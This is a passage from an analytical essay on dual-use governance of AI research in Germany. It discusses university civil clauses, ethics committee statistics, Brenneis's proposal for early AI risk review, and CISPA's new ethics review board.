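Critics also doubt that anyone can separate civilian from military research. Riebe and colleagues concede that this is difficult because knowledge spills over between the two. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Riebe's dissertation that very little knowledge spills over. The concession also weakens the case for any rule that depends on the distinction, including a civil clause.

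PEASEC replies to the critics that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research. It argues that the clauses prompt discussion and restrict the influence of defense companies' money and of secrecy agreements, and that universities can change how they interpret the clauses over time. This fairly describes the procedure at Darmstadt, where a project with a possible military use can go ahead after discussion. It fits less well at universities that have only a declaration and no procedure for discussion.

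The reply also doesn't reconcile the procedure with TU Darmstadt's clause, which requires research to pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes "exclusively". If military-related research can still go ahead, the commitment is weaker than it sounds, and people who want a real ban have reason to be disappointed. Critics who want universities to help develop weapons won't be satisfied either, because they want the research to be allowed, not just discussed.

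### Ethics committees for AI research

Germany already has many committees that could review dual-use in AI. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert count at least 122 that advise on security-relevant research, meaning work that others could misuse to harm people, their rights or property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. These committees serve more than 300 research institutions. In the joint committee's surveys, they reported at least 124 cases of such research between 2016 and 2023, nine of which received an outright negative vote.

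That is about one case per committee in eight years. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of serious concern is a rare exception. The interviews with car developers suggest that the number may also be low because researchers who never connect their work with misuse have no reason to consult a committee. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because they only cover cases that reached a committee.

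In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) proposes giving ethics committees a larger role in AI research. Because AI is hard to govern once it exists, he wants researchers to assess its risks early, using checklists and pre-registration (recording their plans before they begin). The committees would then evaluate the dual-use implications through review processes designed for AI, much as medical committees review studies on patients. At Darmstadt, by contrast, researchers first fill in a questionnaire about their own project, and the committee considers only projects that seem concerning.

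Outside review would catch some risks that researchers overlook in their own work, but the comparison with medicine has limits. A medical committee mostly protects a study's participants, and it can check what the researchers plan to do to them. No committee could check the plans of a stranger who modifies the pedestrian detector years later. Committees that see one case every eight years would also need more staff to review every AI project, and the presidents of the DFG and Leopoldina have already warned against giving them too many new tasks.

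CISPA, a German research center for cybersecurity, is trying something close to what Brenneis proposes. *A Unicorn in Cybersecurity* (Michely, 2026) describes its new ethics review board, which two philosophers and two of the center's computer scientists set up. The board also reviews projects without human participants or personal data, and weighs their risks against their benefits to society. Major conferences recommend approval from such a board for many submissions, so researchers have a reason to apply even when they see no danger in their work.
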